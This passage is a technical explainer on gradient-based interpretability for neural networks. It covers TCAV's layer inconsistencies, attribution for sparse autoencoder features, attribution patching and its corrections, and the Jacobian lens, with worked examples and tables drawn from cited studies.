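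Fifty people who saw saliency maps of these networks identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The comparison favours TCAV somewhat, because the researchers read its scores directly and didn't test whether other people would interpret them correctly.

TCAV can also help experts find a network's mistakes. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, one type of aneurysm had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade, although it is a sign of a more severe grade. This was consistent with the network's errors, because the network often graded mild cases as moderate.

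### Different layers, different answers

TCAV scores for the same concept can contradict each other from layer to layer. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of artificial images with coloured and textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", scores from one layer suggested that crosses count in favour of the class, and scores from another suggested that they count against it. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, scores from a late layer suggested that stripes raise the logits for "tiger" and "leopard", while scores from earlier layers suggested no effect. Yet the concept classifiers could detect stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested.

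The scores differ because of the directions the classifiers find, not because of the gradients. By the chain rule, a small step along v1 in an earlier layer moves the later layer's activations along J·v1, where J is the Jacobian of the layers in between. The logit changes at the same rate whichever layer we use to calculate it, but the later layer's classifier finds a direction v2 that doesn't match J·v1.

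Nicolson and colleagues prove that fixed vectors v1 and v2 can have the same effect on every input only if the layers in between are linear, except for a part that repeats exactly along v1. A ReLU breaks this condition because the same step changes its output on some inputs and not others.

Complete contradictions were uncommon, but for 23% of the scores on Elements and 14% on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers gave the concept's effect the opposite sign from the rest. A user who tests a single layer can't know whether another would give the opposite result, so Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several.

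### Entangled concepts

A CAV can represent more than the concept it is named after. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar. "Red" then received a high score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. They think the network probably did not use colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles.

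That argument is incomplete. In this dataset, a red shape is always a triangle, so the network could use red as extra evidence and still recognise triangles of other colours. Changing the colour of the shapes and measuring the logit would show whether it uses red this way. The TCAV score can't show this, because a step along the "red" direction is also partly a step towards "triangle".

The choice of negative examples also matters. For a network that detects melanoma, Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for features that doctors look for in skin lesions. The classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy with random images as negatives, compared with 60–75% when the negatives were images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. A classifier at 50% has learned nothing about the concept, but its vector still produces a TCAV score.

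### Counting signs

The TCAV score counts a sensitivity of 0.01 the same as a sensitivity of 10. In the two-activation example, suppose the activations for another set of random photographs average (0, 2). Then v becomes (0.8, 0.6), and the sensitivities of the five zebra photographs become 2.2, 0.5, −0.2, 0.7 and −0.4. Their average rises from 0.42 to 0.56, but the TCAV score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because the sensitivity of photograph 3 is now negative.

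Using more random images may not make TCAV scores stable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that the variance of the scores fell at first as the number of random images grew, but then often levelled off. The paper suggests that when an image's sensitivity is near zero, its sign keeps changing even after the CAV has become stable.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces each yes-or-no vote with Φ(α·S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α controls how sharply the vote changes around S = 0. With α = 1, photograph 3's vote changes from 0.58 to 0.42 instead of from 1 to 0, and the score for all five photographs changes only from 0.61 to 0.64.

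Schnoor and colleagues also note that TCAV counts a sensitivity of exactly zero the same as a negative one. Saturation is therefore a problem here too. If the logit has levelled off along v for every zebra photograph, the TCAV score is 0, and a reader may conclude that stripes count against "zebra".

### What and where together

In a convolutional network, activations correspond to positions in the image, so a CAV can represent a concept in a particular place. Nicolson and colleagues trained separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right, and tested them on the class "striped triangles on the left". Stripes on the left had a high score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from the null score. A user can learn from these scores both what the network responds to and roughly where.

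Concept relevance propagation (Achtibat et al., 2023) also aims to combine the two kinds of evidence. Schnoor and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of layer-wise relevance propagation, so its results may depend on the rule used to pass scores back. Sixt and colleagues found that some of these rules lose the information from later layers.

### Gradients for sparse autoencoder features

TCAV can test only the concepts that a user has thought of. An SAE instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the model's activations, without labels. For an activation vector h, a simple version computes

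f = ReLU(W·h + b)

h ≈ f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + c

where f_i is the activity of feature i, d_i is its direction, and b and c are constant vectors. Training adjusts the weights W, the directions and the constants so that the sum comes close to h while few features are active at once.

Marks and colleagues used gradients to choose among such features in their work on sparse feature circuits. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, describe the calculation. A program inserts the SAE into the model's forward pass, backpropagates from an output m, and multiplies each feature's gradient by its activity:

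attribution of feature i = f_i · ∂m/∂f_i

This is gradient times input, applied to features instead of pixels. It estimates how much switching the feature off would lower m. Like other gradient-based estimates, it can be wrong for a change this large.

Changing f_i moves the activations along d_i, so ∂m/∂f_i equals ∇m · d_i. This is TCAV's directional derivative with a direction from the dictionary in place of the CAV. Suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activity of 3 on the first zebra photograph. Its sensitivity is 2.0, so its attribution is 3 × 2.0 = 6. A feature with a sensitivity of 5 but no activity gets an attribution of zero. Unlike TCAV, the method therefore accounts for whether the feature is active on the input.

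The dictionary provides the candidate directions, and the gradient estimates how much each one contributes to the output. The concept is named in a separate step, usually by a person or a language model that looks at texts on which the feature is active and writes a description.

A feature's description can differ from its use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) picked the eight features whose average activity differed most between sentences with and without the phrase "living room". One feature's description was "mentions of living rooms". Another feature helped to separate the training sentences, but its description was "objects and materials related to scientific experiments".

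Kantamneni and colleagues note that nobody has a ground truth for the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. As an indirect test, they trained probes on SAE features for 113 classification tasks. When they added these probes to a set of ordinary methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each task, average performance fell slightly. They do cite a promising result from Marks and colleagues, who used SAE features to find and remove a bias in a classifier, but that result covers a single case.

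Ranking by gradients can also fail. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learned a ranking by training directly on interventions. They tested whether a language model kept its behaviour when only the top-ranked parts retained their normal activations. On their main measure, the learned ranking beat the gradient-based ones for SAE features and for the other kinds of components they tried.

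### Large effects and side effects

Mueller and colleagues tested whether changing the feature chosen for one concept also affects other concepts. They generated sentences with known labels for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. To see whether correlated concepts are harder to separate, they also varied how often positive sentiment and science occurred together in the training data.

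The features looked well separated when measured by correlation. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over many features. Probe performance generally levelled off at about ten features.

The researchers then chose the feature whose activity correlated most with each concept, and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer measured the change in the log-odds of every concept. The selectivity of a feature is

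selectivity = |change in its own concept| / (sum of |changes in the other concepts|)

Suppose a feature for "past tense" changes the log-odds of past tense by 2 and the log-odds of all values of voice, sentiment and domain by a total of 4. Its selectivity is then 0.5. The table shows the average selectivity for correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 between science and positive sentiment, with the selectivity of the best single feature in brackets. Top-K SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, and shift SAEs learn from differences between the activations for two sentences.

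| SAE | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Shift | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The best feature changed its own concept more than all the other concepts combined in only two of the 12 settings. This measure is strict, though, because it adds up seven to nine side effects. At a selectivity of 0.29, the intended effect is still two to three times as large as the average side effect. Setting a feature to five times its maximum also takes the model far outside its normal activations, so smaller changes might have fewer side effects.

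Correlation may pick the wrong features, since work cited earlier found that features that detect a concept in the input often differ from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with gradient attribution. For each concept, they trained a probe on the last layer, backpropagated from the probe's logit, and chose the feature with the highest average attribution.

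The effects on the intended concepts were generally much larger, but the features were, if anything, slightly less selective. Mueller and colleagues show this in heat maps without giving selectivity figures, so the size of the drop is unclear. They suggest that gradient attribution favours features with a large effect on the probe's logit and doesn't penalise effects on anything else. Consider two features that a researcher might choose for "past tense":

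| Feature | Effect on past tense | Total effect on other concepts | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the gradient estimates these effects well, attribution ranks A above B because it measures only the first effect. B would be the better choice for changing only the tense.

The larger effects may also be overstated, because Mueller and colleagues chose the features with probes on the last layer and measured the effects with other probes on the same layer. A feature that moves one probe will probably move the other, even if the model's text changes less.

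### Can we call the feature the concept?

A high attribution is evidence that a feature influences the output, not that its activity tracks a concept. A feature that influences the output and tracks, say, the past tense may still not be the model's representation of it, because changing the feature may also shift sentiment and domain. If ten features share the information, none of them alone is the model's representation of the concept.

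The side effects seem to occur because each feature affects several concepts by itself, not because features interfere with each other. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, whether they had chosen the features by correlation or by gradient. Researchers can therefore predict the result of combining features quite well, but the lack of interaction doesn't show that each feature controls only one concept.

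To find more selective features, researchers could also backpropagate from the probes for sentiment, voice and domain, and prefer features with a high attribution for tense and low attributions for the others. This takes only one backward pass per probe for each input, but a feature chosen this way could still affect a concept for which no one has trained a probe.

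## How does attribution patching find components, and when does it miss them?

Activation patching measures what a component of a language model contributes to an answer by replacing the component's activation with its value from another prompt and seeing how the answer changes. This takes a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate the results of all those runs at once. Researchers can check the estimate against the effect measured by activation patching, whereas a saliency map can rarely be checked this way.

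### Patching one sentence

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). To test whether one attention head in the small language model GPT-2 matters here, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
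2. Run it on a contrast prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John", and store the head's activation.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite the head's activation with the stored one and let the later layers respond.
4. Record how far the logit difference has moved.

If the difference is 3.0 in the first run and 1.2 in the patched run, the effect is −1.8, so the head's normal activation favours "Mary". Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by putting the original activation into the contrast run to see whether it restores the answer.

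The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so patching them one at a time takes 144 runs per pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla 70B reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens, which is too many to patch one at a time.

### The gradient estimate

Neel Nanda's attribution patching replaces the patched runs with a first-order Taylor approximation. Let L(a) be the logit difference as a function of one component's activation a, and let a′ be the activation from the contrast prompt. Then

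L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

Activation patching measures the left side. The right side is gradient times input with the contrast prompt as the baseline. Computing it takes two forward passes, to get a and a′, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient for every component in the model.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component. They ranked the edges by the size of their estimated effect and kept the top ones as a circuit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scored 32,491 edges of GPT-2 this way in 1.6 seconds on one GPU.

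Attribution patching doesn't work with every output measure. Some researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values. Syed and colleagues point out that this divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative. The unpatched model is therefore at a minimum, where every gradient is zero, so attribution patching would give every edge a score of zero.

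The estimate is exact if the output depends linearly on the activation. One nonlinear case is a unit that computes the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises from near 0 to near 1 and has slope σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)).

| Patch | Slope at the start | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 0 | 0.018 | −0.07 | −0.48 |
| From 0 to 4 | 0.25 | +1.00 | +0.48 |

Because of saturation, the estimate for the patch from 4 is about seven times too small. In the other direction, the slope is steepest at the start, so the estimate is twice the true effect. The underestimate does more harm in a search for components, because nobody will check a component that ranks near the bottom. Patching the top-ranked components exactly, as Kramár and colleagues recommend, exposes an overestimate.

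### Good circuits from poor estimates

Syed and colleagues compared their method with ACDC, a slower search that patches edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. They used IOI and two other tasks: completing the documentation of a Python function, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For the right answers, they used circuits that earlier researchers had worked out for each task, largely by hand. Averaged over the tasks, attribution patching separated circuit edges from other edges better than ACDC did, although ACDC did better on one task.

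Yet the estimates were poor. For the edges of a four-layer model on the Python task, a straight line through the estimates accounts for only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by exact patching (R² = 0.27).

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose only the first three of six edges belong to the circuit:

| Edge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
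| Estimate | 2 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

R² is 0.27 here too, mainly because the estimate for edge 2 is three times too large. But the three edges with the highest estimates are the correct ones, and recovering a circuit only requires the important edges to rank above the rest.

The two tests also use different standards. Syed and colleagues compared the circuits with those people had already found, and the estimates with the results of exact patching. Attribution patching can therefore recover known circuits better than ACDC does without approximating exact patching well. They acknowledge that circuits found by people are imperfect, so the better recovery shows agreement with earlier researchers more than accuracy.

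The line fitted to the Python results has a slope of 0.531, which doesn't support Syed and colleagues' conclusion that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here R² is 0.27, so the correlation is 0.52 and the ratio is about 1, which means noise alone would produce this slope. The evidence of overestimation is better for a few extreme edges. When Syed and colleagues moved those activations gradually towards their contrast values, the effect rose steeply at first and then flattened, as it does for the logistic unit patched from 0 to 4.

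On the Python task, running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching kept gave better results than attribution patching alone.

### Two kinds of missed component

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with a large measured effect and a small estimate, and identified two common causes.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is a logistic function of how well the key matches the query. When a head already gives almost all its weight to one word, the slope of that function is small, as it is for the logistic unit at 4. In Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, many of the missed components were queries and keys, and patching them would have changed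 the attention considerably.

The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the layers after them. If the output rises by 3 per unit of attention weight, and the patch from 4 to 0 lowers that weight by 0.48, the estimated effect is 3 · (−0.48) = −1.45 instead of −0.21. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

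To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In a four-layer model, suppose the component is in layer 1 and its whole indirect effect runs through layer 3. Blocking layer 3 gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking layer 2 or 4 gives 0.01, and blocking the component's own layer gives 0. The method divides the sum by one less than the number of layers, which gives 1.02/3 = 0.34. This overestimates the true effect of 0.10, but the component now ranks high enough for someone to check it.

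AtP* is attribution patching with both repairs. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, ordinary attribution patching found important components with less compute than every alternative they tried, and AtP* improved on it. On Pythia-12B, the first repair produced most of the improvement for attention components. It is less clear that the second repair works by undoing cancellation. For the three worst misses it corrected, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two fit the explanation, but the third component had no direct effect to cancel.

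Attribution patching may still miss some components after both repairs. Kramár and colleagues estimate how many by patching random groups of low-ranked components together. If the output hardly changes, a large missed effect is unlikely.

### Averaging along a path

Another repair, borrowed from integrated gradients, is to average the gradient along the path from a to a′. For the logistic unit, averaging the slope at 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 gives −0.48, the true effect. But doing this separately for each head takes several forward and backward passes per head, while exact patching takes only one forward pass per head.

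Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) avoids this extra computation by moving all the activations together. It needs only a few passes per prompt, however many components the model has. But as Zhang and Wang point out, the scores mix each component's own effect with its interactions with other components. Suppose the output is a·b, and both activations are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. Patching either one alone lowers the output by 1. Along the joint path, the average gradient for each is ½, so each gets a score of −½. The scores add up to the total change of −1, but neither equals the effect of patching that component alone.

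Two other methods change the backward pass. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with the propagation rules of layer-wise relevance propagation. GIM changes how gradients pass through the softmax in attention. Attention weights add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. If the others carry the same information, the output barely changes, and both the gradient and exact patching of a single component can make an important component look unimportant. GIM removes the part of the gradient that reflects this compensation.

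### Scoring whole circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether a ranking yields good circuits. It keeps the normal activations of the top-ranked components, patches all the others, and expresses the resulting logit difference as a share of the full model's. It repeats this for circuits of increasing size. One score, CPR, is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. The other, CMD, measures how far the curve is from 1, so lower is better. Zhang and Wang report these scores:

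| Model and task | CPR, attribution patching | CPR, EAP-IG | CMD, attribution patching | CMD, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 | 1.64 | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.086 | 0.070 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 | 3.29 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 0.037 | 0.043 |

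EAP-IG has the higher CPR in every row, but the worse CMD in all three Gemma rows. The two scores can disagree because a logit difference has no upper limit. A CPR of 3.29 means the circuits favour the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model does, so they exaggerate the behaviour.

Arora and colleagues make the same criticism of CPR and add that large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because the largest circuits include almost everything. Their learned ranking led MIB's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. On a second measure, which rewards small circuits that still score the right answer above the wrong one, integrated gradients came close to the learned ranking or beat it, depending on the type of component. The leaderboard gap therefore overstates the learned ranking's advantage in finding small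 circuits.

The poorer gradient methods went wrong mainly on MLP layers, where their rankings differed from the learned one. They mostly agreed with it about attention heads. AttnLRP, which adapts relevance propagation to transformers, was among the methods whose rankings resembled the learned one.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang trace the error of attribution patching to the next term of the Taylor series. With δ for a′ − a,

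true effect − estimate = ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry in the gradient changes as each activation value changes. A program can compute Hδ without building the whole table by computing the gradient g, then backpropagating a second time from the number g·δ.

For the logistic unit at 4, the second derivative is −0.017, so the correction is ½ · 16 · (−0.017) = −0.14. This improves the estimate from −0.07 to −0.21, still less than half the true effect of −0.48. Zhang and Wang reduce the error further by splitting the patch into K equal steps and correcting each one. The bound on a step's remainder shrinks with the cube of its length, and there are K steps, so the bound on the total shrinks by a factor of K². For the logistic unit, four steps give an estimate of −0.48, which matches the true effect to two decimal places.

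They argue that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component, not the component's own nonlinearity. In three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave worse estimates than making no correction.

Zhang and Wang classify AtP* as a repair that uses only local curvature. On the attention heads of Pythia-410M, their version of AtP* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and their own correction reduced it to 1.0%. But they patched the heads' outputs, and the first repair in AtP* is meant for queries and keys, so this comparison provides little evidence of how well that repair works there.

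### When to distrust an estimate

The second-order term also provides a warning. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |estimate|)

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. The patch from 4 to 0 scores 0.14/0.07, or about 1.9, which is a clear warning. But a low score doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The patch from 0 to 4 scores zero because the logistic function has no curvature at 0, even though the estimate is twice the true effect.

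On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had such a large error. On the IOI task with GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting everything, with 28% of the computation. In a test on three models with a threshold of 0.3, the median error fell by only 10 to 30%.

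### Errors on the most important heads

Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the table, IG moves one head at a time and uses ten points. "Facts" is the task of completing factual statements, and "Years" is the task with the war.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG | GIM |
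|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2, Years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Pythia-410M, Facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
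| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |

The five-step correction removes most of the error on IOI for every model except Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang also report that one step reduces the error on attention heads by 72 to 90%, but that figure matches the median over all heads. For the five most important heads, the improvement is usually much smaller.

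On factual statements in Pythia-410M, IG and the five-step correction agree with each other, but both are off by about 64%. This is puzzling because, with enough points, IG for a single head should reproduce the effect of exact patching, and the five-step correction should approach the same value. Something other than curvature probably accounts for most of this error. More points don't seem to help. On Pythia's IOI task, IG had an error of 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35.

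GIM does worse than plain attribution patching in every row except GPT-2's Years task. As Zhang and Wang acknowledge, this isn't a fair test of GIM, which aims to find faithful circuits rather than estimate the effect of patching one component alone. If two heads can replace each other, a method that gives both a high score may be right about the circuit, even though patching either head alone has little effect.

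### A head that ranked 27th

Attribution patching can leave an important head out of a circuit by underestimating its effect. In a test on GPT-2 with 50 IOI sentences, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would have left it out of the circuit. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

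Attribution patching found 19 of the top 20 heads from exact patching without the correction, and all 20 with it. The uncorrected ranking was therefore already good on this task, though the correction matters to someone studying the head it missed.

### When the correction makes things worse

On Pythia-410M's IOI task, a single correction step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. The activation changed so much that the curvature at the starting point no longer described the rest of the path.

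The logistic unit shows the same problem when we patch it from 1 to 9. The true effect is +0.27. The first-order estimate is +1.57 and the second-order term is −2.91, so the corrected estimate is −1.33. This is further from the true effect and has the wrong sign. Using four steps brings the corrected estimate to +0.22. The reliability score of 1.85 rightly marks the first-order estimate as doubtful, but it doesn't show that one step of correction would make the estimate worse.

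How much computation this saves also depends on how a program computes the correction. Computing a separate second-order term for each component takes at least one more backward pass per component, which is more work than the forward pass that exact patching needs. Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that changes all components together and assigns each one a share of the result. But those shares include interactions between components, as in EAP-IG. In the a·b example, the first-order estimate of −1 for each activation is already exact, and the shortcut would change it to −½.

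This also weakens their argument that IG is infeasible on large models. They estimate that IG for single heads on Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 days per task on one GPU, using 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Exact patching of the same 1,024 heads takes 1,024 forward passes.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

If exact patching is feasible for some components, the errors in their estimates may help to correct the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patch a sample of components exactly, take the median error and add it to the estimates for all the unmeasured components. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.60, the median is 0.03. Adding the mean, 0.14, would shift most estimates too far.

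The sample has to include components with small estimates. When the researchers took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the result got worse in eight of nine settings.

On the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this correction reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact patching of the neurons with the largest estimates. But both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction therefore mainly improves the many small estimates, which matter less to someone looking for a few key components.

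A component's errors can also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured each component's typical error on some prompts and used it to correct the component's estimated average effect on new ones. This reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79% for factual statements but raised it by 52% on IOI with Qwen2.5-7B. A possible reason for the increase is that they measured components on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors there may not have been typical. A user can't tell whether the correction will help without measuring some effects on new prompts.

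### From one model to another

The accuracy of the estimates can differ sharply between similar models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and patched layers of the part that generates movements. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero.

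On π0.5, changed directions caused some of the worst failures. In several layers the estimate was close to zero, while exact patching showed a strong negative effect. But leaving these cases out raised the correlation only to 0.097. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that nonlinearities build up over the later layers. Their output measure may also contribute. It is the squared difference between the predicted movement and a recorded one, so its gradient is near zero when the two are already close, much as with the KL divergence.

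At the other extreme, Zhang and Wang found correlations above 0.999 between estimated and exact effects for individual sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2. Patching one feature probably changes the activations only slightly, so a linear approximation works well. Researchers who move to a new model, task or type of component should therefore first compare some estimates with exact patching.

A ranking that is accurate for one set of prompts may not hold for another. Zhang and Wang cite Maxime Méloux and colleagues, who found that EAP-IG's results were unstable when the prompts or the method's settings changed. The second-order correction doesn't address this, because it reduces the error on a given prompt, not the variation between prompts. Repeating the analysis on different samples of prompts would show which components appear consistently.

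### What exact patching leaves open

An exact effect still depends on the output measure and the contrast prompt. Consider two contrasts for the sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink:

| Prompt | Answer | Position of the giver's name in the opening pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Mary and John went, John gave | Mary | Second |
| Contrast 1: Mary and John went, Mary gave | John | First |
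| Contrast 2: John and Mary went, Mary gave | John | Second |

Suppose a head encodes only whether the giver's name came first or second. Its activation changes under contrast 1 but not under contrast 2, so patching it with contrast 2 has no effect, even if the model can't answer correctly without it. Patching a head that encodes only that the next word should be a name has no effect under either contrast, since both leave this unchanged.

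Patching one component at a time can also miss joint effects. Arora and colleagues note that a complete account would require patching every subset of components. For GPT-2's 144 heads, that is 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

As with sparse autoencoder features, a measured effect doesn't identify the concept involved. Wulff and Cangelosi say their experiments show whether and where language influences a robot's movements, not whether the model interprets the instruction correctly. Zhang and Wang describe L4H11 as a head that detects repeated words, but its effect of 0.765 would fit other roles equally well. Contrast 1 changes the giver's name, its position in the opening pair and the correct answer together, so a head that responds to any one of them could have a large effect. Contrast 2 would help separate them because it changes the name and the answer but not the position.

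## When do descriptions built from gradients carry information about concepts?

Attribution patching can show that a component matters to an answer, but not which concept is involved. Researchers have tried to get information about concepts from gradients by averaging them over many inputs, averaging products of gradients, and training networks whose gradients are less erratic. Each approach changes what the gradients describe, so each needs its own evidence that the result carries information about concepts.

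### A Jacobian that fits only one input

The Jacobian for a single input can reproduce a network's output exactly without revealing anything general about the network. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives the output, because the network is linear as long as the same ReLUs stay active. This holds even when the weights are random, so the exact match is not evidence that the network has learned a concept.

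Language models contain other nonlinear functions, such as x·σ(x), where σ is the logistic function. A program can get an exact match here too by treating σ(x) as a constant fixed at its current value. The slope is then σ(x), and multiplying it by x gives the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite work that does this for a whole language model and calls the result a "detached Jacobian". The table shows what happens if we keep the constant computed at x = 2 and change the input.

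| Input | True output | Output with the constant for x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 2.1 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.76 |

The linear map matches the function exactly at 2 but is useless at −2. Even close to 2, its slope is too small because it leaves out the change in σ(x). Such a map may help trace one output back to the tokens that produced it. But a concept such as "spider" should play a similar role in many sentences, and a map that changes with every input doesn't show whether it does.

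### Averaging over contexts

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues developed at Anthropic, averages Jacobians over many contexts to keep the effects that recur. Suppose the logit of "spider" depends on two activations, a and b, and its gradient is (2, 3) in half of all contexts and (2, −3) in the other half. The average is (2, 0). It keeps the effect of a, because raising a increases the logit in every context, but the effect of b changes sign between contexts and cancels out.

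To build and use the lens for one layer, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model on a text and compute the Jacobian from the residual stream at one token position in that layer to the final residual stream, at the same position and all later ones.
2. Average these Jacobians over token positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This gives a single matrix J for the layer.
3. Take an activation h from a new prompt and multiply it by J, which stands in for all the remaining layers.
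4. Apply the model's own last steps, which rescale the vector and turn it into a score for every token with the unembedding matrix W.

In one formula, this is

readout = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The tokens at the top of the list are those the activation tends to make the model produce, at the current position or a later one. Including later positions matters because a model may need the concept "spider" to compute an answer long before it writes the word, or without ever writing it.

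In practice, the method differs slightly from this outline. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, J ends one layer before the last because including the last layer sometimes added noise. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the published code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 positions of each text because their activations are atypical.

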